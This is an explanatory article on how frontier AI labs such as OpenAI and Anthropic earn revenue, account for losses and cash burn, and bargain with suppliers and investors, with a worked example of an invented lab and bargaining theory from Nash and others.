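# Revenue, losses and funding of frontier AI labs and their bargaining position

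## How a frontier AI lab earns, spends and bargains

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They spend heavily on computing power, mostly before they earn the income to pay for it, and cover the shortfall with money from investors, the cloud companies that rent them chips, or a parent company. The size of the shortfall and who covers it affect which demands a lab can refuse from suppliers, investors or governments.

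OpenAI and Anthropic are the main independent labs. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, develops its models in-house, and xAI, the maker of Grok, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising and publish no separate accounts for their labs, so most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

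### What the labs sell and what they pay for

Individuals mostly pay a lab a fixed monthly subscription. Businesses that build a model into their own work usually pay by the token, a fragment of text, code or image that the model takes in or puts out. OpenAI said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). Usage fees still brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The third source of income is advertising, which has long funded Google and Meta and which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026.

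Little of this income is secure. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described the company's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Muppidi and Hirsch write in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time.

A lab's biggest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power it uses to train models and run them for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes how Anthropic classifies its costs. Running Claude for paying customers goes under "cost of revenue". Training, research and the company's own use of its models go under research and development. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud companies take when they resell the models. Each category also includes staff pay. In the first half of 2026, serving customers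 took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill, so most of its compute spending went on models and research that might earn money later.

That delay is built into the business because a lab has to train a model before anyone can buy it, and it needs chips, buildings and electricity before it can train. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out that the company must book much of it years in advance, before it knows how much its customers will use. A lab that misjudges demand either turns customers away or pays for idle machines.

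A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity in future years. If it is non-cancellable, the lab must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Terms vary. Muppidi and Hirsch report that from 2027 Anthropic can leave one lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. A much larger deal with Amazon runs to 2036. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

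### A year at an invented lab

Larch is an invented lab. Its customers use $0.3 billion worth of its models a month in the first quarter, $0.5 billion in the second, $0.7 billion in the third and $1.0 billion in the fourth. A third of the year's sales go through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company sells other firms' software and keeps a fifth of the price, which comes to $0.5 billion for the year. In December customers also pay $0.5 billion in advance for next year's subscriptions.

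Larch spends $8 billion renting compute, $3 billion of it to serve customers and $5 billion for training. It pays its staff $1.5 billion in cash and $1 billion in shares, and spends $0.5 billion on everything else. In January it buys $4 billion of servers, which it expects to last four years.

Larch borrows $2 billion in January on a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, in this case a tenth of the company. In December investors put in another $10 billion at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, which is the value of all the earlier shares, including the lender's tenth, at the price the new investors pay. Adding the new cash gives a post-money valuation of $60 billion.

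| Measure | Working, in $ billion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, gross | 3 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 1.0) | 7.5 |
| Recognised revenue, net | 7.5 − 0.5 marketplace fee | 7.0 |
| Annualized revenue in December, gross | 1.0 × 12 | 12.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.0 compute + 2.5 pay + 0.5 other + 0.5 fee + 1.0 servers − 7.5 revenue | 5.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 5.0 − 1.0 pay in shares | 4.0 |
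| Net loss | 5.0 + 3.0 fair-value charge | 8.0 |
| Cash burn | (8.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 4.0) − (7.0 + 0.5) | 6.5 |

Recognised revenue is income that a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Larch may book a subscription only as it delivers the service, so December's advance payments count as cash this year and as revenue next year. Annualised revenue, or the run rate, projects a year's revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. Larch has never earned $12 billion in a year, and it will not next year if a few large customers leave in January.

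A company using gross reporting books the customer's full payment for a sale through a partner, while one using net reporting books only what is left after the partner's cut. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, which leaves room for judgement. Larch's operating loss is the same either way, because net reporting leaves the partner's cut out of both revenue and costs. However, its December run rate falls from $12 billion to $11.2 billion on a net basis.

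The operating loss is business costs, including research, minus revenue, before financing and valuation items. It includes only a quarter of the servers' price because Larch spreads that cost over four years. An adjusted operating loss excludes costs the company selects, usually pay in shares. Excluding that pay is defensible for estimating how long the cash will last. For other purposes, it makes the business look healthier than it is, because staff would want more cash if they could not have shares.

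Net loss is the loss after every item, including accounting charges that involve no cash payment. Between January and December, the lender's right to a tenth of Larch rose in value from the $2 billion lent to $5 billion. Larch owes the lender that right, so it books the $3 billion increase as a loss. This is a fair-value charge, and it makes a company's net loss grow when investors value the company more highly. A charge of this kind made up most of Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's cash flow was positive in the same six months.

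Cash burn, or negative free cash flow, is the amount by which a company's cash spending, including on equipment, exceeds the cash its business brings in. Larch's cash burn is higher than its operating loss because it paid for all the servers at once. Because it raised $12 billion, Larch still has $5.5 billion more in the bank than it had in January.

In November, Larch signed a non-cancellable contract for $30 billion of compute over five years, starting the year after next. The contract is worth four times this year's revenue, but it appears in none of the table's seven lines because Larch has neither received nor paid for anything yet. It is disclosed in the notes to the accounts. The table also doesn't show who lent Larch the $2 billion. Suppose it was the cloud company that rents Larch its chips. Investors call this circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then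 spends the money on the supplier's products. Larch does use the chips, but a quarter of the $8 billion that the cloud company books as revenue began as its own money.

### Where the figures come from

Outsiders rarely see all of a lab's figures at once, and they reach the public through channels of very different quality. From the most to the least reliable, these are:

1. Audited annual accounts, such as those in a prospectus (S-1), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. An outside auditor has checked them, and investors can sue over serious misstatements. Half-year figures in the same document usually get a lighter review, and auditors do not vouch for run rates or customer counts.
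2. Filings by the other party to a deal. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traced one Anthropic contract to SpaceX's prospectus, complete with monthly price and exit terms. A reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave turned up only in a CoreWeave press release.
3. Court papers. Witnesses testify under oath and opposing lawyers can challenge them, but each side picks the documents that help its case.
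4. Leaked internal accounts. These are often the numbers that managers themselves used. The reader cannot always tell a draft from a final version, or gross from net.
5. Investor presentations. The company writes them to raise money, chooses which measures to show and fills them with projections.
6. Press reports that cite unnamed people. Good reporters check such figures with several sources, but the accounting basis often gets lost on the way.

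Following this order means using older figures. Anthropic's prospectus of late October 2026 had full accounts only up to the end of June, so third-quarter figures had to come from the press. Readers of even a good document can also disagree over what to count. Using the same prospectus, Daily Sabah put spending commitments with six partners at more than $500 billion, while The New York Times counted every listed contract at its maximum and reached $807 billion.

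### Dividing a surplus

A lab that needs chips or money has to agree a price with whoever has them. The standard model of such a negotiation comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from a deal and can divide the gain in many ways. He gave each of them a utility, a number for how much that person wants an outcome, and set it at zero for no deal. He then laid down conditions for a reasonable settlement:

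- The two do not settle on a deal if some other possible deal would leave both better off.
- If they would pick a certain deal from a wide range, they still pick it when someone strikes other deals off the list.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.

The only rule that meets all the conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains. Utility has no natural unit, so Nash rescaled both people's numbers until this deal gave each a gain of 1. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1, which is already the largest possible. Every possible deal therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one edge on the line where the gains add up to 2. If every deal in the square were available, the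 first and third conditions would require (1, 1). Under the second condition, removing the deals that aren't available doesn't change that choice.

When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, the rule gives each side what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

A party's outside option is what it gets if a negotiation fails. Suppose a lab and a cloud company can earn $10 billion together. Without a deal, the lab could earn $2 billion using another supplier, and the cloud company could earn $2 billion renting its chips to someone else. The deal adds $6 billion, and if they split that equally, each ends up with $5 billion. If a rival supplier then makes the lab an offer worth $4 billion, the deal adds only $4 billion. With the same equal split, the lab gets $6 billion and the cloud company gets $4 billion. The rival's offer earns the lab an extra $1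 billion even though the lab never accepts it.

A shortage of cash weakens the lab's bargaining position. If the lab would run out of money without this deal and lose $2 billion by shutting down projects, its outside option is −$2 billion. By the same calculation, the lab then gets $3 billion and the cloud company gets $7 billion.

Nash assumed that both sides are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences, though real negotiators try to hide theirs. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) makes his answer more believable. It models two parties who take turns making offers and are under pressure to settle, either because they are impatient or because talks may collapse. As that pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's. In this model, "no deal" means each side's income during the talks if the pressure is impatience,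 or its position after they fail if the pressure is the risk of collapse.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that outside options should not be put directly into Nash's formula, because an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it. Suppose the lab and the cloud company earn nothing from their project while they argue, and would otherwise split the $10 billion equally. A rival offer worth $4 billion then changes nothing, because the lab will not give up $5 billion for it. If the rival offer is worth $6 billion, the cloud company has to match it. In their experiment, this prediction did well against the conventional one. Naming an alternative supplier therefore gives a lab leverage only if the lab would be better off switching.

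### Hold-up and dependence

Outside options also change after the parties sign. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer at that site would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500, and the owner loses less by accepting than by refusing. The publisher has then taken almost $2,000 a day that the owner counted on when buying the press.

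This is called hold-up, which means using a partner's sunk, hard-to-redirect investment to get better terms from that partner. The press owner can do it too, because the newspaper has to come out tomorrow. An owner who invents a breakdown or threatens to remove the press can demand more than $5,500. Going to court helps the newspaper little if it misses issues in the meantime.

Klein and colleagues expected companies to protect themselves by owning the asset, signing long contracts, or dealing with partners who would lose future business if they cheated. Some companies also pay for standby facilities or avoid specialised investment. In support, they noted that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and print anywhere, generally did not. This comparison of two trades fits the theory but does not test it.

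A company that builds a data centre for one AI lab is in the position of the press owner, and a lab that has tuned its software to one maker's chips is in the position of the newspaper. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. Using several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to exploit Anthropic's dependence on its chips.

Hold-up concerns the terms of a contract, but some partners also want things that no contract mentions, and organisation theory is more useful than economics for understanding these. The basic idea comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which defines A's dependence on B as rising with how much A wants what B can provide and falling with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals that dependence. Since A may also have power over B, power belongs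 to the relation between them, and it makes little sense to call a company powerful without saying over whom. The weaker side can rebalance the relation by wanting the thing less, finding other sources, making itself more valuable to the stronger side, or joining with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied this to companies and called it resource dependence. They argued that dependence grows with the importance of a resource, how few organisations control it, and how freely those organisations can decide who gets it. They also reported that American defence contractors that relied more on government business gave more positive replies to women seeking jobs, as affirmative action law required. Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more profit to invest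 in an area the government wanted to develop. These are correlations, and firms that agree with a government may simply seek out its contracts. Still, they match the prediction that companies comply with a large customer's wishes even on matters unrelated to its purchases.

Other parts of the theory have weaker support. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, reviewed the evidence that companies manage dependence through mergers and by giving board seats to the firms they depend on. Much of it compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the companies in them. By the 1990s, executives tended to think that putting a supplier on the board was a bad idea. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book and found that most citations were ceremonial. They thought scholars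 had neglected the book's best idea, that an organisation depends on several others at once, and they want incompatible things. A lab that needs a cloud company's chips, an investor's money and a government's contracts is in this position, and giving way to one can lose it the support of another.

### When the debtor has the power

A lender can also depend on its borrower. In a May 1945 memo to the British Cabinet, reproduced on the quotation site WIST, the economist John Maynard Keynes repeated the old saying that a man who owes his banker £1,000 is at the banker's mercy, but if he owes £1 million, the banker is at his.

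Nash's arithmetic explains the saying, but it also shows that a debtor gains from its creditor's exposure only if failure would hurt the creditor more than the debtor. In the earlier example, the lab and the cloud company have $10 billion to divide and outside options of $2 billion each, so each gets $5 billion. If the cloud company builds data centres that only this lab can fill, and would lose $2 billion without a deal, the lab's share rises to $7 billion. But if the lab would collapse without a deal and also lose $2 billion, the split goes back to $5 billion each.

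Economists worked out a similar logic for the developing-country debts of the 1980s. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff 1986), countries with large debts negotiate to repay only part of them, and lenders may gain nothing from being able to threaten harsher penalties. A company's investors also depend on its people. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore 1994) studies an entrepreneur who cannot promise to stay. Because the project is worth less without its founder, the risk of departure limits how much the investor can ever claim. This limit is serious for anyone financing an AI lab, where a few hundred researchers could find other jobs within weeks.

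Creditors who cannot make a borrower pay may look for someone else who will. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, Western governments end up contributing to debt settlements that the borrower and its creditors would have reached without them. A backstop is a promise made in advance by a government or another third party to cover debts if the borrower cannot. Davis and Cobb list growing "too big to fail" among the ways a company can reduce its dependence on others, and note that it had recently worked well for several American financial institutions.

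## OpenAI's annualized revenue: $70 billion or $50 billion

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, reported that the company's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion in late September 2026. The sources said it had grown more than 70% since the start of July and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. Other outlets soon carried similar figures. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was almost $50 billion at the end of September. Both figures describe the same month, so the $20 billion gap comes from different methods of calculation.

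The $50 billion figure has better support. It comes from investor documents, and OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said in an interview that the company had ended the third quarter close to that level (*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times).

### Where the $70 billion came from

Business Today describes an apparent mistake about dates. Investors had tried to work out whether OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $40 billion in August. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown 70%, they added 70% to the $40 billion and got $68 billion, the figure CNBC reported. However, the 70% growth began at the start of July, so the August figure already included part of it and the investors counted that part twice.

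Other reports attribute the difference to accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, wrote that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment when a cloud company sells its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. An AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News cited a slightly different explanation, that the higher figure counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia.

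It is also unclear who did the calculation. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) traces the gap to the investors. But *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had indicated a figure near $70 billion to investors at a separate event. If so, the company gave investors two figures for the same month, about $20 billion apart.

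The Financial Times described the $40 billion as a grossed-up estimate too, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. If it was a gross figure for the end of June, adding 70% correctly gave a gross figure for September. If it was OpenAI's usual measure for August, adding 70% was a mistake.

The growth figures suggest a mistake. If 70% growth brought OpenAI to $50 billion, its run rate at the end of June was about $29.4 billion. *OpenAI*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, puts growth from then until mid-August at 35%, which would give $39.7 billion. That is close to the figure in Benzinga's August story *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the run rate had risen more than 20% in July alone. So OpenAI could have reached $40 billion in August without anyone grossing up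 its sales.

The accounting explanation is still possible. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that counting partner sales in full would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, which was then about $25 billion. OpenAI kept 20 cents of each dollar, so this implies up to $10 billion of partner sales a year. For full counting to add $20 billion by September, partner sales would have had to reach $25 billion a year. They would have grown to at least two and a half times their April level while the company's overall run rate doubled. That is fast but believable, since OpenAI's business sales doubled in three months. All the sources for the accounting explanation are anonymous, and several outlets may have spoken to the same person.

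### A $100 sale, gross and net

Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model. If the model is Claude, the cloud company keeps about $16, according to a Reuters analysis of what Anthropic pays its partners. If it is an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft keeps $80 and OpenAI gets $20, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. The table shows both sales under both methods, with invented figures for the lab's other costs.

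| | Claude, gross | Claude, net | OpenAI on Azure, gross | OpenAI on Azure, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 | $100 | $20 |
| Partner's share, booked as a cost | $16 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Lab's other costs (assumed) | $60 | $60 | $12 | $12 |
| Operating result | $24 | $24 | $8 | $8 |
| Operating result as a share of revenue | 24% | 29% | 8% | 40% |

As in Larch's accounts, the operating result is the same under both methods, but the profit margin differs because net reporting divides the same profit by a smaller revenue figure. A lab that reports gross therefore looks bigger and less profitable than an otherwise identical lab that reports net.

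The labs use different methods because they take different views of who controls the sale. Anthropic considers itself the main provider when a cloud company sells Claude, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider on Azure. Accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator. OpenAI doesn't report everything net, either. The Decoder notes that it reported its revenue before deducting the 20% it gave Microsoft under their agreement.

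The two labs' revenues are not fully comparable even when the same method is used for both. Counting a $100 Azure sale at its gross value adds $80 to OpenAI's revenue, all of which Microsoft keeps. Converting a $100 Claude sale to net takes only $16 off Anthropic's revenue. To judge what each lab has available to pay its own bills, it makes more sense to convert Anthropic's revenue to net.

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was probably about $16 billion before partners' fees. State of AI's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Racing to Become the Same Company* (2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate doubled between the end of December and early March to more than $19 billion, which suggests first-quarter revenue of $4 billion to $5 billion.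 Reuters found that partners took about 16% of sales that made up half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If those proportions held, fees were 8% of revenue, or $1.3 billion, and net revenue was about $14.7 billion.

This is an estimate, and the share of sales that went through partners may have changed as the company grew. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, to between $14.4 billion and $15 billion. OpenAI's revenue in the same six months was $12.4 billion, so Anthropic was ahead under either method.

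### Checking the run rate against revenue

OpenAI's recognised revenue gives an independent check on the run rate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relied on press reports about an investor presentation of 10 November, reports revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, up by about half from the second. That is $40 billion a year, well short of $50 billion, but the quarter includes July, when sales were much lower. If the run rate grew at a steady percentage from $29.4 billion to $50 billion over the quarter, it averaged about $39 billion, which gives $9.7 billion in quarterly revenue. Sacra says that OpenAI excludes licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals from its run rate, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

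A $70 billion run rate fails this check if it was calculated by OpenAI's usual method. Reaching it from $29.4 billion would have required 138% growth in three months, and nobody reported anything close to that. The figure could be right on a gross basis, but it would then include billions of dollars that OpenAI never recognises as revenue.

### When a month stands in for a year

Projecting a year's revenue from recent sales works best when income barely changes from month to month. Subscription income is fairly steady, but usage fees can vary widely because a business customer can run a large project in March and almost nothing in April. OpenAI's measure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

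Annualized revenue depends heavily on the period used. GMT8 Press reported that in February 2026, OpenAI's latest four weeks of sales gave an annualized figure of $25 billion, while its best recent week alone would have given about $30 billion. GMT8 Press also says OpenAI multiplies four weeks of income by 12, but The Decoder says 13. A year has 13 four-week periods, so using 12 would lower the result by about 8%.

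When revenue is growing quickly, the run rate overstates the past year's revenue and understates the next year's. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*. But its actual revenue for 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *As costs mount OpenAI touts early advertising win*. An April column in Semafor treated the $21 billion as the previous year's revenue and compared it with the run rate at the time, $25 billion, which implied growth of only 19% in 2026. By September, the run rate had doubled to $50 billion.

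OpenAI told investors in early October that it expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), which calculates that this required 40% growth in three months. But annualized revenue stopped growing and was still $50 billion at the end of November. One person familiar with the figures told the Wall Street Journal that this was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion.

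The Journal's sources largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, so the widely reported 70% growth came from a quarter that ended with a popular release. Anyone who extended that trend into the autumn would have badly overestimated OpenAI's revenue. If December's sales match November's, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion and 2026 revenue about $35 billion, $15 billion less than the run rate.

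### Shares rise and fall on one number

Much of the market's interest in OpenAI's revenue concerns the companies that sell to it. Shares in Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, were up 5.3% on 29 September, the day the $70 billion figure came out. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's compute backlog, the capacity customers have ordered but not yet received (CNA, *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*).

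Oracle's shares fell more than 5% on 8 October, after the Financial Times report. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, closed down 1.4% that day, and an index of chipmakers fell 3.4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers*. A sharp rise in oil prices over tensions with Iran and long-term US government bond yields, which hit multi-decade highs before easing, also contributed to the declines. But Oracle and the chipmakers fell much more than the broader S&P 500, which lost 0.5%.

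The December report on flat sales caused another fall in share prices. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and major OpenAI shareholder, dropped as much as 10% in Tokyo, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. South Korea's main share index lost 5.2% on 4 December, and NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* lists the revenue news as a contributing factor. By then OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was seeking from new investors.

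### Is annualized revenue worth reporting?

Critics object that annualized revenue, a projection from one month, looks like a year's income. Reuters calls it a "sometimes misleading sales metric". Mills argues that it suits early-stage start-ups much better than companies preparing to go public, whose investors will want actual revenue. It has no standard definition, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) notes that companies measure it differently. Albergotti warns that leaked figures in the press rarely match the ones companies publish when they go public.

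The argument for using annualized revenue is that recognised revenue arrives late. When a company's sales grow 70% in a quarter, last year's accounts are a poor guide to its present size, and even a quarterly figure averages over a period of rapid change. Labs also order compute so far ahead that they and their suppliers want the most recent evidence of demand. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, describes the figures as key to understanding demand for the most advanced models. AFP likewise reports that investors treat them as the clearest signal of demand for AI.

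The stall in OpenAI's sales supports this defence. Third-quarter revenue was up by half and gave no sign of trouble, but the run rate showed within two months that growth had stopped. A run rate is most useful for tracking one company that calculates it the same way each month, and much less useful for ranking OpenAI against Anthropic.

Companies also have a reason to prefer annualized revenue while sales are rising, because it is higher than the revenue they have just booked. Infobae argues that the AI industry raises money more on growth than on the amount of revenue, so a flat run rate hurts a lab even when its revenue is very large. In December, OpenAI could point to advertising in ChatGPT, which had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, a figure also projected from a short period of fast growth.

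## OpenAI's losses and cash burn, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 covered less than 40% of its costs. The best evidence is a set of audited accounts that the independent journalist Ed Zitron described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Tolomia reported in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026) that the Financial Times checked the documents and that OpenAI declined to comment on them.

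Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* points out that Zitron, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, had earlier accused the company of massively inflating its sales. The documents did not support him on that point, because they confirmed the $13 billion.

### From operating loss to net loss

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
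| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In both years, OpenAI spent more on research and development than it earned in revenue. Sales and marketing was the only cost that grew faster than revenue, so the operating loss shrank relative to revenue even though it more than doubled in dollars. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion, about half of OpenAI's total costs, and this dependence affected later negotiations between the two companies.

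The net loss is much larger than the operating loss, and OpenAI reached its headline figure in several steps:

| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Plus fair-value charge on convertible interests and warrants | 41.55 |
| Less interest income and other items | 2.12 |
| Net loss of the whole group | 60.35 |
| Less the share of "noncontrolling members" | 17.87 |
| Less the share of "redeemable noncontrolling interests" | 3.95 |
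| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 38.53 |

The fair-value charge works like the one in Larch's accounts. It arose because OpenAI's investors held convertible rights instead of shares until the company became a public benefit corporation in late 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that the charge should not recur after the restructuring.

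The last two adjustments are standard in group accounts. A parent company includes all of a subsidiary's losses in its own accounts, then assigns part of them to the subsidiary's other owners. Zitron found the adjustments unclear and wrote that OpenAI used them to lower its net loss by "removing" costs, but they only assigned part of the group's $60.35 billion loss to other owners.

The Financial Times also reported a loss of about $8 billion, which excludes the fair-value charge, share-based pay and Microsoft credits that OpenAI could use instead of cash to buy computing. Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attribute the whole difference between this figure and $38.5 billion to the charge. This is an easy mistake to make because the Financial Times put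 the charge at roughly $30 billion, and subtracting that from $38.5 billion leaves $8.5 billion.

However, the group's loss without the full $41.55 billion charge was $18.8 billion, so about $11 billion of other costs must also be excluded to reach $8 billion. The $30 billion is probably OpenAI's share of the charge after the split with other owners, though the reports do not explain the difference. The audited operating loss is $20.92 billion, not $8 billion as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

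### Dollars spent and dollars lost

The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026) reported that OpenAI spent $2.37 to generate each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025. These numbers are the operating loss per dollar of revenue:

- **Loss per dollar in 2025:** 20.92 ÷ 13.07 = $1.60
- **Spending per dollar in 2025:** 34.0 ÷ 13.07 = $2.60

OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $3.37 in 2024. Ars Technica and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) correctly express these ratios as operating losses of 160% of revenue in 2025 and 237% in 2024.

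The error misleads readers who compare the figure with earlier forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in 2025 against sales of $13 billion, or $1.69 per dollar of sales. Compared with that forecast, $1.60 looks like a small improvement, but total costs were $12 billion higher than forecast.

### Why OpenAI burned less cash than it lost

OpenAI burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The $8.5 billion figure that also circulates was a September 2025 projection, according to the source check in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Annual Cash Burn*. The Decoder's headline *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* overstates the cash burn more than fourfold because $34 billion was the company's total costs.

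The operating loss was therefore about $13 billion larger than the burn. Several things explain the gap:

- **Pay in shares.** This came to $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, an article in Zitron's newsletter.
- **Microsoft's computing credits.** OpenAI books the cost of the computing it uses, but pays with the credits.
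- **Unpaid bills.** OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. Any part of that debt that built up during 2025 counted as a cost before OpenAI paid it.
- **Advance payments.** As with Larch's December subscriptions, the cash comes in before the revenue.

Buying equipment has the opposite effect, as it did for Larch. Zitron's report does not give the year's total for share pay or credits, so the $13 billion cannot be broken down exactly. As a rough check, the forecast in Fortune put the 2025 loss at $9 billion, close to the actual cash burn, and total spending about $12 billion below the audited costs, so OpenAI was probably leaving most non-cash costs out of the numbers it gave investors.

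Cash burn is a better measure than losses of how long OpenAI can keep operating, but part of the gap between the two is temporary, because OpenAI will have to pay cash for the same computing when its credits run out.

The accounts also help answer Zitron's 2025 question about where OpenAI's money was going. OpenAI had a net loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of that year, and he inferred from Microsoft's disclosures that it lost another $12 billion in the third quarter. Together those losses exceed the operating loss for the whole year, so a large part of them must have come from items such as the fair-value charge, which used no cash.

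### Losses and burn in 2026

OpenAI's results for 2026 come from documents it gave investors, and they are adjusted figures that leave out pay in shares.

| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Adjusted operating loss, $ billion | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 7.0 | 122% |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | 150% |
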